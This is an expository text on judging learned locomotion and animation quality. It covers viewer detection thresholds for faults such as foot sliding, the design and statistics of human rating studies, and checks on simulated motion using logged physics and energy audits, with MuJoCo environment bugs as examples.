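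Small timing errors can also have clearly visible effects. In *FauxThrow*, Yamac and O'Sullivan (2022) made a virtual character release a ball 10 to 50 milliseconds too early or too late, and 34 people judged 176 clips as original or modified. Errors of 10 milliseconds were not statistically distinguishable from the original, but all larger errors were. For long throws, the share of viewers who called a clip modified correlated strongly with the error in the angle of the ball's path (0.88 to 0.93) but weakly or not at all with the error in its speed (−0.02 to 0.30). The hand turns quickly around the moment of release, so a tiny delay can send the ball in a visibly wrong direction.

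Viewers noticed early releases more often than late ones in overarm throws, but late releases more often in underarm throws. (The paper's results and conclusion agree on this, but its abstract reverses it.) For short throws, viewers judged more than 30% of the unmodified clips to be modified. At that false-alarm rate, a fault that viewers flag half the time has a d′ of only about 0.5, so using 50% as the detection threshold would overstate their sensitivity.

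### Sliding feet and stretching legs

Foot sliding is probably the most useful fault to have a threshold for, because it is common in both animation and learned gaits. *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters* describes an experiment using clips with controlled amounts of slipping. The paper reports that simple camera motion may raise the threshold, and suggests that animators could use this to hide slipping. Researchers looking for faults need to see the slipping, which is another reason to film the feet with a fixed camera.

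*Perceptual evaluation of footskate cleanup* (Pražák, Hoyet and O'Sullivan, 2011) reports that in most conditions people could see sliding of less than 21 millimeters. That is about four pixels at the scale used earlier, 5 millimeters per pixel for a 1.5-meter figure. A foot that is on the ground for a fifth of a second would slide that far at only about 0.1 meters per second.

They also compared two ways of repairing the slide. One lengthened the character's limbs so that the feet could stay in place. The other adjusted the joint angles and smoothed the resulting path. Viewers always preferred a repaired clip to a sliding one, however large the repair, and they preferred the version with longer limbs. Real legs don't stretch from step to step, so the motion that looked more natural to viewers was still physically wrong, but its error was less visible than the slide.

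### Forces that viewers misread

Viewers have to infer forces from movement, and they can do so only roughly. In *Can We Distinguish Biological Motions of Virtual Humans?*, Hoyet, Multon and colleagues (2010) recorded a person lifting dumbbells of 2 to 10 kilograms. Eighteen people watched pairs of lifts, one of them always a 6-kilogram lift, and chose the heavier. Half the pairs were real video, and half showed a virtual human performing the same recorded motion. The researchers hid the dumbbell and blurred the lifter's face in both.

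On the real video, viewers recognized 2 and 3 kilograms as lighter than 6 in more than 95% of comparisons, 4 kilograms as lighter in 71%, and 10 kilograms as heavier in 75%. They did badly with weights closer to 6 kilograms, mostly judging the 5-kilogram lift to be heavier than the 6-kilogram one and picking the 7- and 8-kilogram lifts as heavier less than 30% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so viewers were drawing the wrong conclusion from something they saw in these lifts. Each weight had only one recorded lift, and a person never lifts the same weight in quite the same way twice, so the chosen recordings may have been misleading.

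Hoyet and colleagues estimate that viewers need a weight difference of about half the reference weight to tell two lifts apart. Yet their earlier analysis of the joint movements had found statistically significant differences between lifts only one kilogram apart, so the recorded motion contained information that viewers didn't extract. Many viewers said they had judged by the speed of the shoulder, which that analysis had shown to be useless for telling the lifts apart.

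The virtual human was not significantly worse than the video, although viewers said it was harder to judge because they could not see the muscles contract. The result was close to the usual cutoff for significance (p = 0.056), and a study of 18 people could have missed a modest difference.

### How the figure and the fault interact

Hodgins and colleagues used a runner from a physics simulation with its own control program, so it is more like a learned policy than the recorded jumps and throws are. Each person judged 40 pairs of clips. In one test the researchers magnified the twist of the torso by up to ten times, and in another they added a slow wobble of at most 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) to the waist, shoulders and neck.

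Viewers scored lower on the twist than on the wobble. Different people took the two tests, and the steps between the clips may not have been equally hard, so this is only weak evidence that the twist is harder to see. The result does fit the rest of the research, which finds that a fault's size relative to the original movement is a poor predictor of whether people will see it.

The solid body's advantage over the stick figure also depended on who was watching. For the torso twist, it averaged 0.43 across all viewers, but 0.73 among those who did clearly better than chance with at least one of the figures. Viewers who can't see the fault on either figure gain nothing from the solid body, so including them lowers the average.

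### Applying this to rollout videos

None of these experiments used a learned controller, so we can only infer how their results apply to rollouts. Most used edited recordings of one or a few people and changed one thing at a time, while a rollout can have several faults at once. Viewers usually knew that some clips contained errors, and often knew what kind to expect. Vicovaro and colleagues told viewers that the ball might be too fast or too slow and let them hold a real tennis ball. Hodgins and colleagues told viewers to expect changes only in the upper body and offered a prize for the best score.

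A researcher who glances at a rollout while thinking about the learning curve will probably notice fewer errors. An experiment on hand-tracking errors in virtual reality, presented at the ACM Symposium on Applied Perception, found that viewers were less sensitive to the errors while memorizing something, but could still detect some.

Individual thresholds also vary widely around the average. For slowed underarm throws, Vicovaro and colleagues report an average threshold of 14.0% with a standard error of 2.7 points. With 15 viewers, this implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, so some people would reject a very small change and others would accept a change of 25%.

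Viewers have the best instincts for errors in mid-air, but a simulated body rarely makes them. Once the body is off the ground, the physics engine moves its center of mass along the correct arc whatever the policy does. If a foot sinks into the floor and the engine's correction throws the body upward, the takeoff speed is wrong, but the flight that follows is right for that speed. To catch this exploit, a viewer would have to notice that the legs did not push hard enough for such a jump. In the throwing results, people often accepted a ball that was nearly 50% too fast, which suggests that many viewers would miss it.

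The exception is a video that plays at the wrong speed. Slowing a clip down by a factor of s divides the apparent gravity by s². In the slow-motion Walker2d clip described earlier, s is about 4.2, so gravity looks about 17 times too weak. The sped-up HalfCheetah clip seems to have 2.25 times normal gravity. Viewers who rate jumps by gravity would probably call both clips unnatural because of the playback speed, not the policy.

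The weight-lifting results suggest that effort is hard to judge by eye. If people can't tell a 6-kilogram lift from an 8-kilogram one, they are unlikely to notice that a simulated knee uses 30% more torque than a real motor could supply, though the recorded torques would show this immediately.

**Plain bodies.** MuJoCo's standard figures consist mostly of capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. They have more volume than a stick figure but lack a face, hands, muscles and the detailed contours of a human body. The experiments with different figures suggest that people will be less sensitive to some faults on such a body than on a realistic one, so a policy may look worse when the same motion is drawn on a more detailed figure.

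The usual side view probably makes viewers even less sensitive to some faults, such as sideways drift and twisting. Viewing angle also mattered in the throwing experiments, where Yamac and O'Sullivan found that viewers were more likely to call overarm throws modified than underarm ones, but only when they watched from the side.

**Bodies unlike any animal's.** HalfCheetah has one front leg and one back leg, a build no animal has. If viewers rely on learned templates, they have to borrow one from dogs or people. They might then tolerate larger errors, as they do with a bouncing ball, or object to a gait that suits the body, like that of the rolling robot with four side-by-side legs. For such bodies, it makes sense to give more weight to faults that don't depend on the species, such as a planted foot that slides or a limb that passes through the floor, and less to a general impression that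 the gait is odd.

Researchers can easily use saved states to test how well they notice errors themselves, instead of relying on other people's thresholds. Moving the whole Walker2d figure forward by an extra 20 millimeters during one footfall makes the planted foot slide by that amount and leaves the pose unchanged. A colleague can make 20 such clips, mix them with 20 untouched ones and hide the labels. If the researcher flags 15 of the altered clips and 4 of the others, d′ is about 1.5.

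The 75% hit rate can then be used to correct the failure-rate bounds. When a viewer sees no sliding in ten clips, the upper bound on the share of rollouts with the fault is normally 26%. It rises to about 35% if the viewer misses a quarter of 20-millimeter slides.

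## Running a study of how natural a motion looks

Detection thresholds help only with known faults. Nobody knows in advance which faults to look for in a new policy, so researchers often show clips to a group of people and ask how natural the movement looks, as in the Puppeteer comparison.

Such studies are easy to run, but there is evidence from speech synthesis that subtle design choices can change both the ratings and the ranking of systems. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024), which surveys user studies of computer-generated gestures, cites this evidence. It also found that the surveyed papers didn't specify which clips were selected, and that the videos people judged were never released.

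### Pairs or a scale

In a paired comparison, a viewer sees two clips and answers a stated question about which looks better. With a rating scale, the viewer gives each clip a number. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) prefers paired comparisons because people generally find choosing easier than rating and their answers are more robust. Two viewers may agree that one walk looks better than another but disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

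Comparing every pair of k policies takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so three policies need 3 but ten need 45. Showing four candidates at once, as *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* does, reduces the work.

The Puppeteer comparison couldn't measure how close the winner came to a real person. A study can measure this by including recordings of real people in the comparison. *Think Before You Move* (2025) did this with 38 paid participants, who chose the generated motion over the real one about 40% of the time. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would have chosen each about 50% of the time. A 60–40 split in a two-way choice corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.36, so viewers could barely distinguish the two.

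In *Quality assessment of 3D human animation*, Rekik, Wuhrer and colleagues (2025) showed 48 participants a recorded person on the left as a reference and a distorted copy on the right. Participants rated the visible degradation from 1 (imperceptible) to 5 (very annoying). To limit fatigue, half of them rated walking clips and half rated hopping clips. Each person rated 125 clips in about half an hour, and each clip received 24 ratings.

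The reference gives every rater the same starting point, but most rollouts have no reference to compare against. For example, there is no recording of how a Walker2d ought to run. This design therefore works mainly for policies that imitate a particular recording.

### Wording the question

Answers to a vague question are hard to interpret. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025) points out that when people only say which of two videos they prefer, it isn't clear which aspects of the motion they are judging. Someone asked which rollout is "better" might choose the faster figure or the one that finished the task.

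Izadpanah, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models*, asked separate questions about naturalness and errors. They compared Kimodo, a program built to generate human motion, with a general video generator whose output they converted into 3D movement. For each of 26 pairs, 43 people answered "Which motion looks more like a real person moving?", "Which motion has fewer visible errors?", and a question about how well the motion matched its text description.

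In the first of three experiments, where both programs worked from text alone, the video generator won 72% of the answers on naturalness and lost 13%. On visible errors, it won 63% and lost 12%. Ties were more common on visible errors (25%) than on naturalness (15%), perhaps because people can form an overall impression of a movement without being able to point to a mistake.

Sometimes different policies win on the two questions. In *Learning Physics-Based Full-Body Human Reaching and Grasping from Brief Walking References*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk to a table, pick up an object and carry it away. Their 100 volunteers compared policies on four aspects of general quality, such as the approach to the table, and on four specific faults: shuffling, sliding, nearly losing balance, and exaggerated or unnecessary movement.

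One rival policy had learned from recordings of real reaching as well as walking. In simple scenes, raters chose it only 38% of the time for general quality but 55% of the time for having fewer faults. Asking only one of these questions would have given an incomplete answer.

If both clips look bad, a forced choice still produces a winner. *LYRIC* (Han, Meng and colleagues, 2026) let people choose "neither". Its 14 participants judged simulated characters handling objects. Ten of each person's comparisons were between a new controller and an older one, InterMimic. The new controller received 78.8% of the choices on naturalness and 64.7% on how well it followed a recorded motion.

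However, the two controllers' shares add up to 100% on both questions, and no whole number of votes out of 140 comes to 64.7%. The paper apparently leaves out the "neither" answers before calculating its percentages, so readers can't see how often people rejected both clips, which would have been the main benefit of offering the option.

Izadpanah and colleagues offered "About the same" and "Cannot judge" but counted both as ties. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* has the most informative choices, "all good" and "all bad", because they distinguish a tie between two fine walks from a tie between two terrible ones.

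### Preparing the clips

Researchers should again draw the clips at random. Li, Lin and colleagues randomly drew four sets of scene settings for each policy. *A Unified Framework for Motion Reasoning and Generation in Human Interaction* (2024) had people rate hand-picked clips in one part of its study and random ones in another. Reporting the two parts separately would show how much hand-picking raises the ratings.

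Randomly chosen clips may include falls, and one fall can decide a comparison regardless of how the rest of the gait looks. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to keep these clips. If they keep them, the result mixes naturalness with task success. If they remove them, the result applies only to successful rollouts, and the paper should report how many clips they removed.

The two policies in each comparison need the same starting state, command, body, floor, camera and playback speed. Li, Lin and colleagues showed each motion from three viewpoints.

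Most clips in the gesture studies last 8 to 15 seconds. A five-second clip is long enough to show several steps of a walk but could miss an occasional stumble. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* showed its clips at 8 frames per second to make them easier to rate, but that frame rate can't properly represent a tremor faster than 4 Hz.

Viewers shouldn't know which policy made which clip, and neither policy should always appear on the same side. Suppose two policies are equally good, but a fifth of the answers come from people who always click left. If policy A is always on the left, it wins 60% of the votes. If the sides are shuffled, the careless votes split evenly and A gets 50%. Han and colleagues shuffled both the order of the trials and the letters identifying the candidates. Rekik and colleagues kept the recording on the left because their participants needed to know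 which clip was the reference.

### Training and checking the raters

Participants need practice with the task. Rekik and colleagues showed them five examples with suggested scores and then gave them three practice clips. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* had its raters answer ten trial questions and gave them feedback. This revealed that they were misjudging camera motion. The drawback of training is that people who have just learned to look for sliding feet will notice more of them than an ordinary audience would.

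Attention checks catch people who click without watching. *Think Before You Move* inserted messages at random points telling participants which clip to select, and all 38 people passed. *StayStill* (2026), a study of animated characters standing idle, discarded all answers from anyone who failed a check. Someone clicking at random has a 50% chance of passing one two-way check but only a 6% chance of passing four. Passing every check shows only that a person was paying attention. The researcher can test whether their judgments are stable by repeating a few pairs with the sides swapped.

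Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance, because two people who guess between two clips will agree half the time. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of the pairs and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.6. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* tested agreement by having ten people answer the same 312 questions. With six options per question, chance agreement is about 17% if people use all the options equally, so the same raw agreement would give a higher kappa than it does with two options.

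Agreement may be low even among careful raters, because the clips look about equally natural or because people have different ideas of what looks natural. Removing the raters who disagree with the majority will raise agreement in either case.

### The Motion Turing Test

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger rating study in *Towards Motion Turing Test*. They propose that a robot's motion passes the test if people can't tell it from a human's by the movement alone. Because a metal shell would reveal which videos showed robots, they used software to estimate the pose in each video and redrew the motion on a plain model of a human body.

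The study used 1,000 five-second clips covering 15 kinds of action. Half show people and half robots. Of the robot clips, 257 come from real machines, many of them filmed at robot exhibitions and competitions in 2025, and 243 come from simulation. Thirty raters scored every clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human) without knowing its source, which took each rater almost 17 hours.

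The table shows mean scores for five of the actions, after the researchers had excluded five raters.

| Action | People | Real robots | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | not given |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.41 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |

People scored higher than robots in every action listed. The gap between people and real robots was 1.31 points for walking and 3.23 for jumping. Simulated robots scored higher than real ones, but this is weak evidence about learned policies, because the simulated clips came from recordings of human motion adapted to a robot's body.

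*Towards Motion Turing Test* excluded raters who were in the worst quarter on both squared distance from the average scores and rank correlation with them (which is 1 when two people put the clips in the same order). Because this rule is relative, it can remove people even from a careful group. Here it made little difference, raising the mean correlation from 0.52 to 0.55. The remaining 25 raters were typically about one point away from the average on a given clip. That is moderate agreement, though averaging 25 scores per clip removes much of the noise.

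**Human clips average below 5.** In the published categories, their averages run from 3.13 for skiing to 4.43 for jumping. A robot's 2.61 for walking should therefore be compared with the human average of 3.92, not with 5. One reason may be that raters avoid the top of a scale. Some of the human clips also show volunteers imitating robots, which probably lowers the averages if those clips are counted.

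**Pose estimation can change the motion.** The software was designed for people. In a check on 50 robot videos, its estimated joint positions were off by an average of 28 pixels, and the other three methods did worse. It also tends to produce smooth motion, so it could remove a real robot's tremor and make the robot look more human. Forcing a robot's proportions onto a human body could make it look less human. An estimated jump also doesn't have to obey gravity, as the robot's real jump did. Human jumps processed with the same software got the highest human score listed, so the software probably isn't the whole reason for the robots' score of 1.20, but it could be part of it.

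The researchers inspected the results frame by frame and removed clips with jitter, distorted bodies or implausible poses. They then kept the "top 500" robot clips. This was a sensible way to remove software errors, but it may also have removed clips in which the robot really did shake or take an implausible pose, so the robot averages could overstate how natural its motion looked.

**People can move like robots.** When volunteers imitated robots, their scores partly overlapped with the robots' scores, and for some matched dance clips the scores were nearly identical. A low score therefore means that a motion fits people's idea of how robots move.

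The scale also doesn't directly measure whether people can tell robots from humans, which the proposed test requires. Asking "person or robot?" after each clip would give hit and false-alarm rates, from which one can calculate d′ for each kind of action.

All the raters were students or researchers aged 20 to 30. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that children or older people might judge the clips differently.

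### Why 200 votes are not 200 independent votes

Suppose 20 people each judge the same ten pairs of clips, one from policy A and one from policy B. Policy A wins 130 of the 200 votes, or 65%. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 200, this gives 58% to 72%, which looks like a clear win for A.

The formula assumes the votes are independent, but they aren't. If B stumbles in one clip, all 20 people may vote against it for that reason. A rater who likes a big arm swing may also favor the same policy ten times.

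To compute an interval by clip, the researcher treats each pair as one observation. Suppose A's votes in the ten pairs were 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide each count by 20 to get A's share in each pair. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.31.
2. Divide the standard deviation by √10, the square root of the number of pairs, to get a standard error of 0.099.
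3. Multiply by 2.26, the value from the t distribution for ten observations, to get a margin of 22 percentage points.

The interval by rater is calculated the same way, using one share for each rater. Suppose 20 raters each make ten choices. One chooses A four times, three choose it five times, six choose it six times, another six choose it seven times, three choose it eight times and one chooses it nine times. The standard deviation of the 20 shares is 0.12, the standard error is 0.028 and the t value is 2.09, so the margin is about 6 percentage points.

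| Unit of analysis | Number of units | 95% interval for A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Single votes | 200 | 58% to 72% |
| Raters | 20 | 59% to 71% |
| Pairs of clips | 10 | 43% to 87% |

The interval by rater shows how much the result might change if other people watched the same ten pairs, and the interval by clip shows how much it might change if the same people watched ten new pairs. The claim that policy A looks more natural than policy B has to hold for new clips, and the interval by clip includes 50%, so this study hasn't established it. For testing that claim, the 200 votes carry about as much information as 23 independent ones.

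Recruiting more people would hardly help, since even unlimited raters would only shrink the margin by clip from 22 points to about 21. A better plan is to use 40 pairs and have each person judge ten, so that each pair gets five votes. This takes the same 200 votes, but the margin falls to about 11 points if the new pairs vary as much as the old ones.

Bootstrapping, or resampling by computer, can replace the t formula. Izadpanah and colleagues used it for an AI model that also judged their clips. They drew prompts at random with replacement, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times to get a 95% interval. A researcher can redraw both the raters and the pairs each time to account for variation in both. In the example, this interval would be close to the interval by clip, since the clips vary much more than the raters do.

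A claim about the training methods, and not just about two trained policies, needs clips from several seeds and an interval by seed.

The same problem affects the published studies. Izadpanah and colleagues' first experiment had 43 participants but only nine pairs of clips. If those pairs varied as much as the ones in the example, the 72% to 13% lead would probably hold up with new clips, but the 61% to 19% lead in their third experiment, which also used nine pairs, might not.

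The results from Li, Lin and colleagues come in steps of 0.25%, as they would if 100 people each gave one answer on each of four aspects. Each person seems to have given one overall verdict per aspect after watching all the scenes. If so, nobody can calculate an interval by clip or tell whether one bad scene decided the result. Recording an answer for each pair avoids this problem.

### What a win establishes

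A win ranks the clips shown, but only on the question asked and for the viewers who answered it. With enough randomly drawn clips, the ranking can extend to the policies' other rollouts under the same conditions. It doesn't show how often a policy fails. In the complex scenes tested by Li, Lin and colleagues, volunteers preferred the new policy to most of its rivals almost unanimously, yet it reached its goal and kept its balance in only 56% of episodes. In the simple scenes, one rival succeeded 86% of the time, close to the new policy's 89%, but volunteers chose that rival less than 1% of the time.

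People can prefer a motion that has more of a particular physical fault, so a win doesn't establish physical soundness either. In Izadpanah and colleagues' first experiment, people judged that the video generator's motion had fewer visible errors than Kimodo's. But over the full set of 65 prompts, the feet in the generator's motion slid at an average of 12.3 centimeters per second while near the ground, compared with 6.2 for Kimodo. Kimodo's lower figure doesn't mean its motion was better overall, because it sometimes produced motions with little movement, which keeps sliding low.

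Li, Liu and colleagues also had people rate XPeng's IRON, the robot that fell over in the Shenzhen shopping mall. Its average rating was 4.36, higher than the 3.92 for people walking.

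## Checking a good-looking motion against logged quantities

Two linked projects, working with the same set of clips, measured how closely people's judgments of a motion track its physical soundness.

### How far looks and physics diverge

MotionPercept, the dataset introduced in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, records people's choices among computer-generated animations of human movement. Each question showed four 2.5-second clips generated from the same prompt. Ten annotators answered 18,260 questions covering about 73,000 clips. In the agreement test described earlier, all ten made the same choice on 82% of the questions. The instructions probably raised agreement by telling annotators to reject clips with jitter, sliding feet or distorted limbs.

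The same team used these choices to train MotionCritic, a neural network that takes a clip's joint rotations and path through space and returns a single score. Each question supplied three training pairs, one for each clip that lost to the winner. If the preferred clip scores C(h) and the rejected clip scores C(l), the training loss is

loss = −log σ(C(h) − C(l))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred clip scores well above the other. On 5,823 pairs kept out of training, MotionCritic gave the preferred clip the higher score 85% of the time.

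Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PP-Motion*, then gave the same clips a physical label, which measures how far a motion must change before a simulated body can perform it:

e = ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the original motion and x′ is the closest version that a simulated human achieved in a physics engine. x′ comes from a controller trained with reinforcement learning to copy the clips, first on the whole dataset and then on each clip separately.

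The label is an upper limit on the distance, because a better controller might get closer. For example, the second round of training cut the average position error from 55.7 to 49.7 millimeters on the main training set, and from 69.2 to 53.8 millimeters on clips from another generator. A difficult but possible motion could therefore get a worse label than it should.

PP-Motion is a scoring network, much like MotionCritic, and is trained on both the human choices and the physical labels. The table shows results for clips from MDM, which generated most of the dataset. Random guessing would match people's choices 50% of the time, and a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the physical labels.

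| Measure | Matches people's choices | Correlation with physical labels |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration of the ground | 50.9% | 0.17 |
| Foot sliding | 52.5% | 0.22 |
| Floating | 55.1% | 0.38 |
| MotionCritic | 85.1% | 0.33 |
| PP-Motion | 85.2% | 0.73 |

MotionCritic predicts people's choices well, but its score accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the physical labels (0.329²). A simple rule that measures floating does slightly better.

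The 0.33 figure does not measure how accurately people judge motion by eye. The annotators compared only clips with the same prompt, so their choices gave MotionCritic no common scale for a jump and a wave. Within 12 individual actions, its correlation with the physical labels ranged from −0.28 to 0.69. The annotators also picked only the best of four clips, which left the other three unranked. In one question shown by Zhao and colleagues, the three rejected clips get PP-Motion scores of −7.5, −0.5 and −1.7. PP-Motion can therefore correlate with the physical labels much more strongly than MotionCritic does and still match people's choices equally often.

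Zhao and colleagues take PP-Motion's slightly higher agreement with human judgments as a sign that physical labels can improve such a score. But the lead is only 0.11 percentage points, or about six pairs, and a variant that skipped one step of the training procedure reached 85.6%. A safer conclusion is that the physical labels did no harm. It is less certain how well either network handles unfamiliar clips. For a second generator, FLAME, they report that MotionCritic agreed with people 68% of the time, while the original MotionCritic paper reports 81%.

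Looks and physics sometimes conflict directly. Zhao and colleagues show one pair in which the preferred clip floats and another in which it slides and sinks into the floor. In both pairs, the rejected clip is more physically plausible. They picked these examples, so we know such conflicts happen but not how often.

### A rollout obeys its simulator, errors included

MDM and FLAME generate poses without computing forces, so their clips can break physical laws. A rollout has to obey the laws in its own physics engine. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, any rollout would get a nearly perfect label in the simulator that produced it, because the closest motion the body can perform is the rollout itself. The label would be informative only in a different simulator or on a real robot.

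The gap between simulated and real physics can be large. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policies for a robot called Saturn Lite. The simulator used for training randomly varied several motor properties, including rotor inertia and the friction that grows with speed, so that the policies would cope with the real motors. The real robot still performed poorly, and it performed satisfactorily only after the researchers also varied static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it starts to move. The simulated motion had followed the simulator's equations, but the original settings didn't account for static friction properly.

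### Environment faults that a video doesn't display

Even the standard test bodies have contained errors that no one could identify from a picture.

Walker2d's left foot has a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, as described earlier, but a still picture doesn't show this difference. A foot starts to slide when the horizontal force on it exceeds the friction value times the vertical force. If those values govern the contact, a horizontal force equal to the vertical force would make the right foot slip but not the left.

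Version 2 came out in 2018, and the Farama Foundation corrected the friction in version 5, which it announced in October 2024, so the fault lasted about six years. The change notes include a link to a GitHub issue but no explanation of how anyone noticed the fault. A plot of the ratio of horizontal to vertical force for each foot could reveal it. While a foot slides, this ratio should be close to that foot's friction value, so the two curves would level off at different heights.

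**Ant's contact forces.** On June 20, 2019, GitHub user pratikac reported that the last 84 of the Ant's 111 observation values, which were supposed to describe contact forces, were always zero. The report, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* (pratikac, 2019), includes a short test that takes random actions and prints the overall size of those 84 values. Pratikac argued that some contact forces should be above zero because the Ant stands on the ground.

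Another user traced the cause to a change listed in the MuJoCo 2.0 release notes. The engine had stopped calling the function that fills in the contact-force values unless the model contained certain force sensors. The floor still pushed on the Ant's feet, so the motion looked normal, but the policy received zeros for the contact forces and the reward no longer penalized them.

The first remedy was to go back to an older version of MuJoCo. Maintainers closed a similar report, *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, although commenters objected that contact forces were part of the reward. In February 2022, JamesKCS reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that 10 million random steps had produced no nonzero contact forces.

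Version 4, released the same year, left contact forces out by default because a comparison seemed to show that the Ant learned worse with them. In December 2022 a maintainer conceded that the comparison had used different reward functions with and without contact forces, according to the discussion copied in Lightrun's *[Bug Report] MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*. Version 5 restored working contact forces as the default, more than five years after the first report.

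How much this affected published results is debatable. One commenter on pratikac's report worried that a new algorithm might seem to beat an old one only because the two papers used different MuJoCo versions. Another replied that comparisons made under the same version remained valid, which seems right. The missing inputs may have mattered more than the lost penalty, which was small. According to the Farama Foundation, the Ant's reward subtracts 0.0005 times the sum of the squared force values, after limiting each value to between −1 and 1. In the working version that JamesKCS also tested, 54 of the 84 values varied, so the penalty could reach at most 0.027 per step, compared with a bonus of 1 for staying up.

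The Humanoid had the same problem with MuJoCo 2.0. In version 4 its contact penalty was always zero, regardless of the engine's output, and the Farama Foundation restored it in version 5, about two years later. The change notes again refer to GitHub issues and don't describe how the problem was discovered. The penalty is 0.0000005 times the squared contact forces, capped at 10, so a force of 1,000 newtons should reduce the reward by at least 0.5 per step, a tenth of the Humanoid's bonus for staying up. In version 4, a landing that hard carried no penalty, and viewers couldn't tell from the video that a term was missing.

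In Pusher, a robot arm has to push an object to a target. The Farama Foundation's *Releases* explain that the object had the density of air. The problem went undetected through years of ordinary use, until bug fixes in MuJoCo 3 made the environment misbehave.

In the simplest and most useful test in this history, JamesKCS printed the minimum and maximum of every observation value over many random steps. Anyone can do this before training and then check whether the values that never change should be constant. Some should be. Even with the older engine, 30 of the Ant's 84 force values never changed, including six for the world itself.

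### Checks for the motion

The checks below use the states, commands and contact forces saved at every physics step. The researcher should compute each check from these raw values, because logged summaries can be wrong. For example, before version 5 of Gymnasium's Ant environment, the logged control cost sometimes contained the contact cost instead.

**Command change.** For commands a, average over all joints and control steps:

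command change = mean of |a(t+1) − a(t)|

With commands between −1 and 1, a policy that switches every joint's command from one limit to the other at every step scores 2. A smooth full-strength swing at frequency f scores about 4 × f × (control step). For Walker2d at 1.5 swings per second this is 0.05, so the tremor that aliasing can hide in a video scores 40 times higher than ordinary leg movement. The same swing scores 0.3 for HalfCheetah because its control step is longer. Dividing the score by the control step makes the two bodies comparable. Commands should be limited to the allowed range before scoring, since anything beyond it never reaches the motors.

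**Foot speed during contact.** Count a foot as planted whenever the vertical force on it exceeds some small value, such as 5% of body weight. Then

slide speed = mean horizontal speed of the foot's contact point over those steps

Multiplying the speed of the point touching the floor by the contact time gives the distance slid in each footfall, which the researcher can compare with the detection thresholds for foot sliding. The ankle's speed is unsuitable because the ankle moves forward even during a good step, as the foot rolls from heel to toe.

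**Penetration depth.** On a flat floor,

depth = max(0, floor height − height of the body's lowest point)

Many engines allow a little overlap and push back in proportion to it, so even a standing body may sink slightly. Its depth while standing still is a fair baseline, and a gait that repeatedly sinks the body several times deeper needs a closer look. For walls, the researcher should calculate the overlap from positions rather than rely on the engine's list of contacts. In the maze where abagaria saw the Ant pass through walls, collision detection failed, so the list might have been empty while the Ant was inside a wall.

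**Left-right asymmetry.** For any quantity with a left value L and a right value R, such as contact time or peak force,

asymmetry = |L − R| / (½(L + R))

The asymmetry is 0 when both sides are equal and 2 when one side does nothing. If the left foot is planted for 0.24 seconds per stride and the right for 0.16, the asymmetry is 0.4. Healthy people are often somewhat asymmetric, so a small value isn't a fault. A large value in an old version of Walker2d may come from the model's mismatched feet.

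**Cost of transport.** For a body of mass m that travels a distance d,

cost of transport = E / (m × g × d)

where E is the energy the motors put in. At each physics step, a motor's work is its torque times the joint's angular speed times the length of the step, and E adds up the positive amounts. For the Ant, which weighs 8.9 newtons, 30 joules of positive work over 10 meters gives a cost of 30 / (8.9 × 10), or about 0.34. The torque should come from the engine and not the command, because a model file can multiply commands by a gear ratio.

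This measure counts only mechanical work, so it underestimates the energy some gaits would use. For example, a real motor would draw current the whole time it held a deep crouch, even though it would do no mechanical work.

### The energy audit

A very low cost of transport may mean an efficient gait, or it may mean that some of the energy came from somewhere other than the motors. An energy audit can help distinguish the two. Between any two moments, the body's energy changes by

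ΔE = W(motors) + W(outside) − losses + W(simulator)

ΔE is the change in kinetic and potential energy, including any energy stored in springs. W(motors) is the motors' net work, so braking counts as negative here. W(outside) is work done by anything else that pushes the body, such as a moving platform. The losses go to friction, damping and impacts. W(simulator) is the remainder, which is energy added by errors in the physics engine.

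Suppose a body gains 40 joules while its motors do 25 joules of work and nothing else pushes it. Then

W(simulator) = 40 − 25 − 0 + losses = 15 joules + losses

Energy losses can't be negative, so the simulator supplied at least 15 joules. If friction and impacts removed 10 joules, the simulator supplied 25. Fifteen joules would lift a 5-kilogram body about 30 centimeters, which is more than enough to improve a jump.

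A soft contact stores energy as the foot presses down and returns it afterward, so an energy audit that starts in the middle of a footfall can show a gain that isn't real. It's safer to run the audit from one flight phase to the next, or between matching points in two strides. The calculation also has rounding and timing errors. Dropping the body with its motors off gives an idea of their size, since its total energy should then never rise.

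An energy audit can come out clean even when the physics was wrong. If the engine wrongly adds 20 joules and impacts remove 30, the total looks like an ordinary loss of 10 joules. Estimating the losses separately makes the test stricter, but this is difficult for contacts.

If the audit finds unexplained energy, the researcher can next try halving the physics time step. For Walker2d, this means changing it from 0.002 to 0.001 seconds and raising frame_skip from 4 to 8, so that the policy still gives 125 commands per second. This usually cuts time-step errors by half or more, so if 15 unexplained joules become 7 or fewer, the time step was probably responsible. If they stay near 15, the researcher should look for a force missing from the audit or an error in the model.

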